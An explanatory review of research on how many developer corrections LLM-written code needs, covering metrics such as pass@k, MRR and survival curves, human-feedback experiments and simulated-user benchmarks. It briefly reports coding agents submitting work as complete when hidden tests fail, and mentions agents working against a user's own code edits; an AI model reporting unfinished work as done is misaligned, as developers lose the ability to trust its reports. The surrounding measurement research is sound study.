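# Human Intervention in LLM Code Generation: How Much Developer Feedback Programs Need Before They Work

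## The correction loop and how its length is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Code is text too, so a developer can describe in ordinary language what a function should do, and an LLM can write it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Codex's first answer worked for 28.8% of 164 short Python problems.

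Models have become far better since then. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents, which are LLMs that can read files, edit them and run commands in a loop before returning to the user. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests on real software projects when each request came alone. When 20 requests came in a chain, each building on the code left by the last, the agents completed 51% of the chains.

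An intervention is anything a developer does to change the outcome after the first request, such as a correction, a hint, an answer to a question, an interruption, or a manual edit. The number of interventions a working program takes depends on the model, the task, and, to a surprising degree, how one counts them.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a developer asks for a Python function `second_largest(nums)` that returns the second-largest number in a list, and gives the example that `[4, 9, 7, 1]` should return 7. The request, its constraints and its examples make up the specification. The model's first attempt, `sorted(nums)[1]`, sorts the list and returns the item at position 1. Python sorts from smallest to largest and counts positions from 0, so the function returns 4 for the example.

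Running the example exposes the mistake, and the software around the model sends back a message such as "expected 7, got 4". Automatic messages like this, including compiler errors, crash reports and failed tests, are called execution feedback. The model receives the request, its own code and the error, and writes `sorted(nums)[-2]`, which counts from the end of the list. This passes the example, so the loop stops after one repair round. A repair round is one pass in which the model receives feedback on a failed program and writes a new version.

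Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, writes the loop as a formula. For a problem p and a model M, the first program is c₀ = M(p), and each later one is

cᵢ = M(p, cᵢ₋₁, eᵢ₋₁)

where e is the error that the previous program produced. Arimbur stops after success or after four repair rounds. Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *ConvCodeWorld*, use nearly the same formula but put a bundle of feedback in place of e: compiler messages, test results, and comments in words. The comments come from a simulated user, a second LLM that plays the developer. A human comment would enter the formula at the same place.

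The function in the example is still wrong, or at least doubtful. For `[5, 5, 3]` it returns 5, where most people would want 3. No test covers this case, so no error message will reveal the problem. The developer has to spot it and write "count repeated values once", after which the model produces `sorted(set(nums))[-2]`. That message is a correction, an intervention in which the developer tells the model its work is wrong, incomplete or off track. The function still crashes on a list with a single element, and someone has to decide what it should do in that case.

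### Why tests stand in for correctness

A program is functionally correct if it does what the developer asked on every valid input. Researchers usually can't test every input, so they run the program on some inputs and compare its outputs with the right ones. Comparing the program's text with a reference solution is less reliable, because very different programs can compute the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, than programs equivalent to the reference. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) also found little correlation between BLEU and success.

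Sample tests are the few input-output pairs that the model may see and run its program against, like `[4, 9, 7, 1]` above. Hidden tests, which the model never sees, determine whether the final program counts as correct. They are needed because a program can pass the sample tests and still be wrong. For example, a function that always returns 7 passes the sample test for `second_largest`.

Studies do not always separate the tests a model sees from the tests that judge its code. Arimbur feeds back errors from the same tests that later decide success, so the success rates after repair describe performance on tests whose failures the model had already seen. In the benchmark by Austin and colleagues, the request includes the same three tests that decide success. They also checked their solutions against held-out tests, which the solutions passed with occasional exceptions.

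Hidden tests can also be too few to catch wrong programs. HumanEval, the set of 164 problems on which Codex scored 28.8%, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. A later version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 per problem, which substantially cuts the number of wrong programs that pass, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). A faulty test setup can also fail correct code. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) ran its setup on patches known to be correct, and 23 of 50 tasks still failed because of faults in the setup, which would otherwise have been counted as the model's errors.

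Agents that write their own tests can still miss mistakes, since a test can contain the same mistake as the code. Cuadron and Gupta call it a silent miss when an agent submits work as complete but the hidden tests fail. Models that reviewed a finished implementation were right about whether it was correct only 53% of the time.

### What counts as an intervention

Developers step in for different reasons. They clarify when the request left something out or the agent asked a question. They also correct the agent, sometimes by hinting at a fix without writing it. In their 2021 experiment on human feedback, Austin and colleagues limited participants to one-sentence hints, which could name Python identifiers but not include large pieces of code. Developers also supply material the model lacks, such as documentation, a description of the algorithm or a password. Finally, they approve actions. Claude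 Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before each action by default.

Developers also edit the code by hand. *SWE-Touch* (2026) studies what happens when a user edits the shared code while an agent is working and asks the agent to build on the edit. It records whether the agent follows the edit or works against it.

These acts take very different amounts of effort. Approving an action takes a click, while explaining a missing business rule may first require a long conversation with a colleague. A count of messages is therefore a poor measure of work. Effort estimates are rare, but *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) gives one: across six programs the user intervened 29 times, between 1 and 11 times per program, at roughly five minutes each. Ten of the interventions clarified the task, six put an agent back on course and three were simple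 restarts. The agents had asked for help 125 times, but another agent, standing in for the user, handled 96 of those requests, so the figure of 29 depends on a filter that another system might not have.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 recorded sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. They estimate effort by the number of characters developers typed per line of code they kept, and acknowledge that this leaves out time spent reading and reviewing the agent's output. The measure also leaves out deletions, which require no message. Developers discarded roughly 30% of the lines their agents had written before committing the rest.

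Studies disagree even on what counts as pushback, a user message that objects to the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues sort it into corrections, rejections and failure reports, count interruptions separately, and treat a message that supplies missing information as a correction. The rules in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) include interruptions but exclude information "the agent could not have had". A message saying that the live database uses a different column name may therefore count as pushback in the first study but not in the second. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 32% of interruptions supplied technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to go on alone.

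### The measures, on ten invented tasks

In a hypothetical test, a model attempts ten tasks, with up to four repair rounds on each and one developer correction per round. It solves four tasks on the first attempt (round 0), two in round 1, one in round 2 and one in round 4. It does not solve the other two.

| Round | Still failing at the start | Solved in this round | Solved so far | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
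| 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% | – |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 70% | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 70% | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 80% | 33% |

The standard measure of a first attempt is pass@1, here 40%. Its general form, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts passes the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n programs per problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging over problems:

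pass@k = average of [1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the n are all wrong. With ten programs of which two are right, and k = 3, the fraction is 56/120 and pass@3 is 53%.

Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts works. No feedback passes between the attempts, so it doesn't measure repair. It also assumes an oracle that can identify a correct program among the attempts. For a version of Codex with extra training, the tests found a working program among 100 samples for 77.5% of problems. When the researchers instead chose a sample by the probability the model assigned to its own text, the figure was 44.5%.

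Recall@n is the share of tasks solved within n repair rounds. In the "solved so far" column, Recall@0 is 40%, Recall@2 is 70%, and Recall@4 is 80%. Arimbur calls this quantity "cumulative pass@1", although by round 4 the model has had five attempts.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) adds speed. Each task scores 1/k, where k is the turn that produced the first correct program, or 0 if none did, and the score is the average over all tasks. With the first attempt as turn 1, the example gives

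MRR = (4 × 1 + 2 × 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.553

Turn numbers can mislead when comparing studies because Han and colleagues call the first attempt turn 0, while Miao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RECODE-H*, call it turn 1. MRR penalizes early delays more than later ones. A task's score falls by 0.5 if it is solved on the second attempt instead of the first, but by only 0.05 if it is solved on the fifth instead of the fourth.

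Models with similar Recall can have very different MRRs. Miao and colleagues gave models 102 coding tasks from research papers and ten turns on each. With the most detailed feedback, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved almost the same share, 71.6% and 70.6%, but their MRRs were 11.9% and 21.0%. Dividing Recall by MRR gives the harmonic mean of the turns on which a model solved its tasks, which is about 6 for GPT-5 and 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1. A person would therefore typically have to write more rounds of feedback for GPT-5.

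The measure that sounds most natural is the mean number of rounds to a correct solution:

mean rounds = (0×4 + 1×2 + 2×1 + 4×1) / 8 = 1.0

The mean number of corrections per solved task is meaningful only alongside the share of tasks solved. Here the mean is one correction over the eight solved tasks, but the developer also wrote four corrections on each of the two failures. That makes 16 corrections for eight working programs, or two per program, and half of them went to tasks that failed. If a weaker model failed the task that took four rounds and did everything else the same, its mean would fall to 4/7, or 0.57 rounds, even though it solved fewer tasks. Recall@4 and MRR would correctly drop, to 70% and 0.533.

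Interventions per session divides all interventions by all sessions, where a session is a whole conversation. If each task is one session, the example gives 16/10 = 1.6. This includes failed sessions but does not distinguish them from successful ones. Anthropic reports that the figure for its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Its post does not define an intervention, so it is unclear whether approvals count. A low number can also mean that nobody checked the code and errors went uncorrected.

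Rates per round also depend on whether the denominator is all problems or only those that had failed. In Arimbur's results on HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gained 9.8 percentage points from repair, or 16 problems each. Llama had failed 54 problems at first and Gemini 22, so Llama repaired 30% of its failures and Gemini 73%. For this reason, *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) reports first-round success, success by the end of round two, and "conditional recovery", the share of first-round failures that the second round fixes.

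That fix rate has its own bias. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) points out that a model that solves most tasks on the first attempt has few left to repair, which can lower its later fix rates even when its overall performance is high. Averaging whether each round improved the program over all rounds and tasks is even worse. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* found that this average counts the empty rounds after a success as failures to improve, so the stronger model looks worse.

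### Tasks that the developer abandons

So far every unsolved task has used all four rounds, but real developers give up earlier. If the developer gave up on one of the two unsolved tasks after round 1, interventions per session would drop from 1.6 to 1.3, even though nothing had improved. The share of tasks solved would be 80% if that task counted as unsolvable and 89% (8 of 9) if it were left out. Neither figure is quite right, because we know only that the program still failed after one repair round.

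Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with patients who leave a trial, and the usual answer is the Kaplan-Meier survival curve. For code, "survival" means that the program still fails. At each round, take the tasks still failing and still under observation (f) and the number solved in that round (s), and multiply the shares that remain:

S(r) = (1 − s₀/f₀) × (1 − s₁/f₁) × … × (1 − sᵣ/fᵣ)

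After round 0, S = 6/10 = 0.6. After round 1, it is 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.4. The abandoned task then leaves the count, so round 2 starts with three tasks and solves one, which gives 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27. Round 3 changes nothing, and round 4 solves one of the two remaining tasks, which lowers S to 0.13. The estimated share solved within four rounds is therefore 87%. The median is the first round at which S falls to one half or lower, which here is round 1. This median takes the unsolved tasks into account.

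Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation*, applied the method to 180 tasks in ABAP, the programming language of SAP's business software, with ten runs per task and up to five repair rounds. GPT-5's curve fell from 0.81 after the first attempt to 0.23 after the fifth round. Because the runs were automated and no developer could abandon them, the curve is just one minus the share solved, with confidence intervals added. The method is more useful for real sessions, where developers may give up before the code works.

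The 87% estimate assumes that abandoned tasks would have gone on much like the ones that stayed, which is probably false. Developers tend to drop tasks that look hopeless, and in that case 87% is too high. The safe bounds in the example are 80%, if the abandoned task would never have been solved, and 90%, if it would have been.

No estimator helps when abandoned sessions are missing from the data altogether. SWE-chat includes session logs only when they come with committed code, so it has no record of sessions in which the developer discarded everything the agent wrote. The recorded sessions have a mean success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if these missing sessions made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, the mean would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2.

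## How many corrections it takes in controlled experiments

Recorded sessions leave out developers who gave up and threw everything away. An experiment can avoid this gap because researchers choose the tasks in advance, limit the number of corrections and count every task that still fails at the end. People wrote the corrections in the 2021 and 2023 experiments described here, but the models were far weaker than today's. The 2026 experiments use recent coding agents, and a simulated user writes the corrections.

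### One-sentence hints in 2021

Austin and colleagues used 50 short Python problems whose wording and tests they had checked by hand. A Google LLM wrote a first program from a description and an example test. If the program failed, a participant could send up to four one-sentence hints. Two people worked on each problem, and an attempt counted as successful once the program passed the tests.

The model solved 30% of the problems without help, 55% after one hint and just over 65% after four. The first hint repaired 36% of the initial failures, and the next three together repaired about 22% of those that remained. The model also solved more problems with one hint than in five independent attempts without feedback. With human help, it solved ten problems it had never solved alone.

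In one of the published conversations, the task was to count the substrings whose digits add up to the substring's length. The string "111" has six such substrings: three single digits, two pairs and the whole string. The model's program looped over start and end positions but stopped one short of the end of the string, so it found only three. The participant could see that the correct answer was 6 and the program returned 3, but the model could not. The participant told the model that the inner loop should run up to `len(n) + 1`, and the model changed that one line.

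That hint showed the model both that the program was wrong and where. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, because no participants were limited to reporting that the program had failed. The closest comparison is the five independent attempts, which are roughly what a developer gets by saying "wrong, try again". One hint helped more than those attempts did, so much of the gain probably came from locating the error. Later experiments vary the content of the feedback directly.

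Many hints dealt with smaller errors, such as a missing import, an undefined variable, or a function that returned True instead of False. One hint was usually enough to fix these. Some hints didn't help at first. In one case, the model was asked to sort the rows of a matrix by their sums and wrote nested loops that compared single entries. The participant suggested Python's built-in `sorted` function, but the model replied that it wasn't familiar with the function. The participant used a second hint to explain what `sorted` does, and the model then wrote a correct one-line program.

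In long conversations, the model often couldn't undo a change that had made its code worse. Asking it to return to its previous answer, or to reuse the function signature from its first answer, rarely worked, and the problem grew with the number of turns.

### Why later hints help less

The curve would flatten even if the model never got confused, because the first hints repair the easy failures and leave the hard ones. Suppose that each hint has a 70% chance of repairing a problem in one half of the failures, and no chance in the other half. The share of problems solved would then rise from 30% to 54.5%, 62%, 64% and 65% over four hints, which is almost exactly what Austin and colleagues found. Yet in this toy model the fourth hint is as likely as the first to repair any given problem.

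What a developer should do depends on which explanation is correct. If the model has lost track, a fresh conversation that includes everything learned so far should help. If the remaining problem is beyond the model, a fresh conversation wastes more time, and the developer should write the code.

A larger experiment provides some evidence for the first explanation. Piccolo, Denny and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating a large language model’s ability to solve programming exercises*, gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 184 Python exercises from an introductory bioinformatics course. ChatGPT solved 139 of them (75.5%) on the first attempt, 166 (90%) within three attempts and 179 (97.3%) within seven. It had not solved the other five after ten attempts.

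Pasting in the original exercise again often worked better than discussing the faulty code. On 13 exercises the researchers sent the exercise again or asked for a different approach, and ChatGPT eventually solved 11 of them. On six others it responded to a first failure by writing code that no longer addressed the exercise, though it recovered later. Nobody tried the same exercises both ways, so these observations are not a controlled comparison.

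The study also has an unusually detailed record of what the corrections contained. The tally adds up to 151 follow-up messages:

| Content of the message | Count |
|---|---|
| Pointed out a logic error | 44 |
| Repeated the original exercise | 30 |
| Described a run-time error | 26 |
| Pointed out a formatting error | 21 |
| Asked for another try | 12 |
| Reworded the exercise | 11 |
| Suggested a small change to the code | 7 |

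A script that ran the code and compared its output with the expected output could have sent something close to most of these messages. Only the 18 messages in the last two rows clearly needed a person. This was partly by design, since the messages came from an instructor with 25 years of programming experience who played a naive programmer and never supplied code. A real beginner, or an expert writing without these restrictions, would have written different messages and perhaps needed a different number of them.

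Dividing the 151 messages by the 179 solved exercises gives 0.84 messages per working program. About 45 of the messages went to the five exercises that ChatGPT never solved, which received nine follow-ups each. All five combined several programming skills, and the solution to one of them was 61 lines long, almost twice as long as any other.

The number of corrections needed also depends heavily on the model. Piccolo and colleagues tried 66 of the exercises on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard solved half of them on the first attempt and 68% within ten. Its success rate after ten attempts was still below ChatGPT's first-attempt rate on the full set.

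### A processor in 125 messages

Larger programs need more conversation, and much of it isn't correction. In *Chip-Chat* (Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, 2023), a hardware engineer and GPT-4 designed a small 8-bit processor together. GPT-4 wrote all of the processor's code in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and the team sent the design off for manufacture.

Of the engineer's 125 messages, only 19 fixed bugs or revised the design after testing had begun. Most of the others specified the processor and asked for its parts one at a time, so they were closer to requests than to corrections.

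The figure of 125 excludes restarts. When a response was poor, the engineer could either explain what was wrong or press a button to discard the response and generate a new one. The engineer pressed the button 65 times, which brings the total to 190 interventions. One request, for the interface of the unit that controls the rest of the processor, needed ten restarts, and the version the engineer accepted still had missing connections.

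Of the 65 restarts, 57 came in the first eight of 19 topics. Blocklove and colleagues attribute the decline to the engineer's growing experience with GPT-4. That is plausible, but the later topics also involved different work, including many small repairs to existing code. With only one engineer and one design, the effects of experience and type of work can't be separated.

The message count doesn't include the engineer's work on testing. GPT-4 repeatedly failed to write usable tests for the design, so the engineer wrote programs by hand that tested all 24 of the processor's instructions.

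### Replaying real sessions with a simulated user

Today's agents seldom fail on exercises as small as those in the 2021 and 2023 studies. For harder material, *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The team, from Meta, started with 11,260 sessions, about half of them from the SWE-chat collection, and kept those in which the user had sent several messages, the agent had done most of the coding, and another agent could redo the work without passwords or live services. This left 109 tasks, just under 1% of the sessions. The selection favors work with a clear result, and every task comes from a session in which the user followed up on the first request.

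Each task begins with the user's opening request and the project as it stood at the start of the original session. The agent works until it hands control back, and a simulated user then receives a summary of what it has done. The simulated user has notes on the original user's goals and constraints, and on what prompted each later message. It stays silent by default, but it can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to check something external.

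Resending the original messages wouldn't work, though it would be easier. For example, the original user's complaint that the agent had deleted a file doesn't apply to an agent that left the file alone.

An LLM writes a list of goals for each task before seeing any of the competing solutions. After a run, the LLM marks each goal as met or unmet, using the code and the results of running it. Goals carry different weights, and a run counts as successful if the goals it met make up at least 85% of the total weight. Every model attempted every task twice.

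To measure the user's effort, Wu and colleagues label each message from the simulated user. Besides corrections, they count nudges, which only imply doubt. "This crashes on an empty list" would be a correction, and "Are you sure this handles an empty list?" a nudge. The score for a run is

User Correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

Each correction counts as 1 and each nudge as 0.2, so a run with two corrections and three nudges scores 2.6. New requests, neutral questions, approvals and background information add nothing to the score, although one message can carry several labels. The 0.2 weight is a judgment call, because a nudge is milder pressure than a correction but nobody has measured how much milder.

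| Model | Runs solved | Tasks solved in both runs | User Correction | User Correction per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 | 2.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 | 3.7 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 | 5.4 |

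The first three columns of figures come from Wu and colleagues. The last divides User Correction by the share of runs solved, which spreads the correction from all runs, including failed ones, over the solved runs. MiniMax-2.7 received 1.6 times as much correction as Claude Opus 4.8 on the original score and 2.5 times as much per solved run.

### What a score of 1.38 means

Claude Opus 4.8's score of 1.38 corrections is an average over all runs, including the 37% that failed despite the corrections, so it does not mean that 1.38 corrections are enough to get a working program. Finding the number needed for success would require a survival curve.

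Some of those failures are weak evidence of the model's ability. Wu and colleagues scored the code from the original sessions the same way, and only about 78% of it passed. About a third of the goals it missed concerned the process, such as finding the root cause before editing or answering a follow-up question, and can't be judged from finished code. Some of the extracted code was incomplete, and a few of the original solutions were flawed. So 63% is better compared with 78% than with 100%, though they don't treat 78% as a strict ceiling.

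Across the seven models, User Correction and the solve rate correlate at −0.92, which Wu and colleagues take as support for the idea that stronger agents need less steering. The correlation is strong, but it rests on very few points, and it weakens to −0.81 without MiniMax-2.7. Among the four models in the middle, the two that solved more runs received slightly more correction, 1.59 against 1.53 and 1.54. With two runs per task, differences that small are probably noise.

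There is also a more basic problem that testing more models wouldn't fix. The simulated user objects to faulty or incomplete work and the judge marks the same work down, so a weak model gets a high correction score and a low solve rate for the same reason. Wu and colleagues wanted to test whether a stronger model needs less intervention to reach the same result. That would require comparing models on runs that ended equally well.

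The simulated user also can't interrupt the agent in the middle of a turn or edit a file, as real developers do. Its messages follow the original user's requests, so it has little basis for responding when a new agent makes a mistake that the original agent never made. By Wu and colleagues' measure, it conveyed between 71% and 74% of the original requests, weighted by importance. Some of the rest had probably become unnecessary because the agent had already done the work, but an agent could also have missed a goal because the simulated user never mentioned it. The share conveyed hardly varies between models, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

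### How closely simulated users match real ones

Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of conversations, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and asked which was real. In 312 judgments, they picked the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulated messages sound right, but weaker evidence that they come at the right moments, and timing determines the correction count.

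*SWE-WhatIf* tests the timing of a simulated user's requests. The simulated user works from a list of what the original user wanted, what would satisfy each want, and the conditions that led the original user to ask. In one session, the original user asked for an explanatory hint in a program's output only after a code review suggested it. The simulated user also asked for the hint in a replay where the suggestion came up, but never did in a replay where the review didn't suggest it.

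The researchers first compared single replies from two simulators with those of the real users on 89 tasks, 65 of them from Wu and colleagues. An LLM judge rated the similarity, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Their own simulator scored 53.2 and Wu and colleagues' scored 51.3, so the two performed similarly and neither came close to matching the real users.

The second test separated the two simulators more clearly. The researchers replayed each session with an agent told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to, and again with the same agent told to avoid them. They scored each replay by the share of goals met, adjusted for how many messages the simulated user sent compared with the real one. If the simulated user is realistic, the second, more careful agent should score higher. With the new simulator, the careful agent won 66.3% of the comparisons. With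 Wu and colleagues' simulator, it won 55.6%, which is not significantly better than chance.

This is a serious problem for anyone using User Correction to measure how much an agent annoys users. The reason seems to be that the simulated user is too passive. In 96% of the replays with Wu and colleagues' simulator, it let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in, which would make the correction count too low. In 45% of replays it also asked for work the real user had never requested, so the errors don't all run in one direction.

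Several things weaken the comparison. *SWE-WhatIf* tests its own simulator against a rival, and it runs all the simulators on GPT-5.6 Luna, which may not be the LLM behind the June results. An LLM assigned the error labels, and its agreement with a human reader was substantial but far from perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The adjusted score counts all messages, whereas User Correction counts only objections.

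Even so, the results fit with a second test, in which an LLM judge compared whole sessions and tried to pick out the real user. Its accuracy was 47.8 percentage points away from chance (50%) with Wu and colleagues' simulator and 24.7 points away with the new one, so it could usually tell both from real users. The human judges in the earlier test had found the task nearly impossible. They saw different replays, but an LLM may also notice patterns over a long session that people skim past.

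In the most direct check of the simulations, sixteen users of coding agents each supplied one of their own sessions and read replays of it in which a simulated version of them worked with three different agents. They said 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Three participants complained that their simulated selves kept insisting on something they would have let go. Such insistence raises the number of corrections counted, whereas a simulated user who is too passive lowers it.

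All of these simulators share assumptions that a larger sample wouldn't remove. In *SWE-WhatIf*, the simulated user treats anything the original user didn't object to as acceptable, although people often tolerate things without saying so. It reads every command the agent runs, while a real developer might skim them. It also gives no feedback on matters that never came up in the recording, so an agent could fill the code with pointless comments without being corrected.

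### Newer models

Later models have not obviously improved on the June results. According to *SWE-WhatIf*, the public leaderboard for Wu and colleagues' benchmark on October 11, 2026 showed solve rates of 61.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 53.2% for Kimi K3, 51.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 50.5% for GPT-6 Sol and 47.7% for GPT-6 Luna. All are below Claude Opus 4.8's 63%. With 109 tasks, each figure has a sampling error of up to about five points, so the difference between the two Opus models could be due to chance. Goals that no finished code can satisfy may also be lowering every model's score. *SWE-WhatIf* doesn't list User Correction scores for the newer models.

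It does report message counts from its own replays of 58 tasks with the same five models. The simulated user sent between 6.2 and 7.1 messages per task, depending on the model, and the models met between 58% and 65% of the goals. The number of messages had almost no relation to the share of goals met, and GPT-6 Luna received the fewest messages and met the fewest goals. The counts include ordinary requests that any agent would receive, and each model ran each task only once, but the results still suggest that the clear relation in the June study may not hold among models that are closer in ability.

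The ranking of the five models also changed with the type of task. On the score that combines goals met with messages sent, GPT-6 Sol came first when the user's later requests didn't depend on what happened during the work. When they did, it came fourth and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first. A single correction rate for each model averages over this difference.

The benchmark *SWE-INTERACT*, by Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, uses a simulated user who starts with a vague request, reveals the requirements step by step and inspects the agent's files. *SWE-WhatIf* tested an adapted version of this simulated user, without access to the files, and found that in 70% of replays it asked for work the real user had never wanted.

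*VibeSWEBench* uses real sessions in which an agent failed, rather than simulated ones, and turns them into single-turn tasks that keep the developer's original corrections. It checks the new agent's work with human-validated tests instead of an LLM judge. Because each task is a single turn, the benchmark measures how well an agent uses a correction but cannot count how many it would have needed.

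## Corrections that supply missing requirements

Every exercise in Piccolo and colleagues' experiment stated what the program should do and came with expected output, so a script could have written most of the follow-up messages. Requests at work are often less complete. Researchers call a request underspecified if it lacks information that even an expert would need to write the right program. Several programs then satisfy the request, and only the user knows which one they want.

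### Two programs that fit the same request

Suppose a developer asks for a function `booking_length(start, end)` that returns the length of a booking in days. For a booking from May 3 to May 5, a hotel that charges per night would want 2, while a car rental company that charges per calendar day would want 3. The hotel would need `(end - start).days`, and the rental company would need `(end - start).days + 1`.

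Both programs run without errors, so execution feedback can't show which one is correct. The model could write its own test, but the expected output, 2 or 3, is missing from the request. Asking the user to approve the test helps because the user then supplies the answer.

Sometimes the project already contains the missing requirement. If the invoicing code multiplies a nightly rate by the number of nights, an agent that reads this code can tell that prices are per night without asking the user. The user has to supply only what the agent can't find there.

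When a request leaves five details unspecified and each has two possible readings, 32 different programs fit it. If the model picks the reading the user wants 80% of the time, independently for each detail, it gets all five right in 33% of cases (0.8⁵). On average it gets one detail wrong (5 × 0.2), so the user has to correct about one per program, provided they notice the mistake.

### Problems cut to one sentence

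In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) measured how much user feedback can make up for missing requirements. They took 545 problems from the benchmarks APPS (interview-style puzzles), LiveCodeBench (more recent puzzles) and ClassEval (which asks for whole Python classes). An LLM cut each puzzle to a one-sentence summary and shortened the method descriptions in ClassEval.

In one APPS problem, two flight attendants serve lunch on a plane, and the program must work out when a given passenger gets a meal. The summary kept this goal but omitted the order in which the attendants serve the seats, and a model can't recover that order by reasoning further about the summary.

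Ten models then had up to five rounds per problem. In each round the model saw the summary, its last program and the latest feedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulated the user and gave feedback in one of four styles: a sentence, a paragraph, suggested changes to specific lines of code, or a rewritten request about as long as the summary. For comparison, the models also criticized and revised their own programs for five rounds with no user. The scores are the average share of test cases passed.

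| Condition | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem, one attempt | 0.335 | 0.699 | 0.714 |
| Summary, self-critique only | 0.034 | 0.274 | 0.483 |
| Summary, sentence feedback | 0.271 | 0.611 | 0.642 |
| Summary, paragraph feedback | 0.381 | 0.655 | 0.679 |
| Summary, code feedback | 0.428 | 0.631 | 0.759 |
| Summary, rewritten request | 0.289 | 0.183 | 0.693 |

On APPS, models scored a tenth as high after five rounds of self-critique as they did with one attempt at the full problem. Some of the missing information concerned output formatting, which matters less than the program's behavior, but missing either kind makes the tests fail.

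On APPS, models did better with paragraph or code feedback than with the full problem upfront. On ClassEval, only code feedback had this advantage. These results don't mean that developers should write vague requests and correct them later, because the simulated user saw the full problem and a correct solution. It was told not to give the solution away, but its feedback could still include hints about the algorithm as well as missing requirements. The models also had more attempts. A real user who knows what they want, but not how to program it, would probably help less. Even with a correct solution to consult, the simulated user misjudged whether a program was correct in 4% to 23% of cases, depending on the dataset and the feedback style.

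The rewritten request did worse than self-critique on LiveCodeBench. Pan and colleagues suggest that models may recognize older, popular problems from a rewritten request, whereas most LiveCodeBench problems are too recent to be in their training data. If so, some of the recovery on APPS came from memorization of the original problems.

With paragraph feedback, the average number of steps to a program that passed every test ranged from 2.7 for DeepSeek-V3 to 3.9 for Gemma-7B across all three datasets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 2.8 steps with paragraphs, 3.0 with code feedback and 3.2 with single sentences. With paragraphs, models averaged as few as 1.8 steps on LiveCodeBench, while every model averaged between 3.3 and 4.0 on ClassEval.

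None of these averages exceeds 4. On APPS, Gemma-7B averaged 3.95 steps with paragraph feedback, although it passed fewer than a tenth of the test cases. Unsolved problems were therefore probably counted as 4, the last of five steps numbered from 0. If so, the averages combine how quickly a model solved problems with how often it failed, and don't show how many corrections a working program takes.

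### When the details arrive one at a time

Pan and colleagues showed each model only its latest program and the latest feedback. In an ordinary conversation the model also sees everything it wrote before, including its wrong guesses, and this makes late information less useful.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into small pieces. The first message gave the general goal, and a simulated user then revealed at most one further detail per turn. For comparison, the models also received either the original instruction or a bulleted list of all the pieces in a single message. The researchers ran fifteen models ten times on each version, on code and five other kinds of task. The table gives the code scores in percent.

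| Model | Full instruction | Bulleted list | One detail per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| Average of all 15 models | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

The bulleted list contains the same information as the conversation, so most of the loss comes from spreading it over several turns. Scores fell by an average of 39% across the six kinds of task. The models did worse even though they could make several attempts in each conversation, which ended as soon as one was correct. They also became erratic, with a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differing by about 50 points.

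Laban and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to models answering too early. The models tended to write a complete solution before they had the details, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then built on the faulty solution, which grew longer with each turn. In the booking example, a model might assume the unit is nights, write the pricing and refund rules on that basis, and change only one of the three places when the user mentions calendar days.

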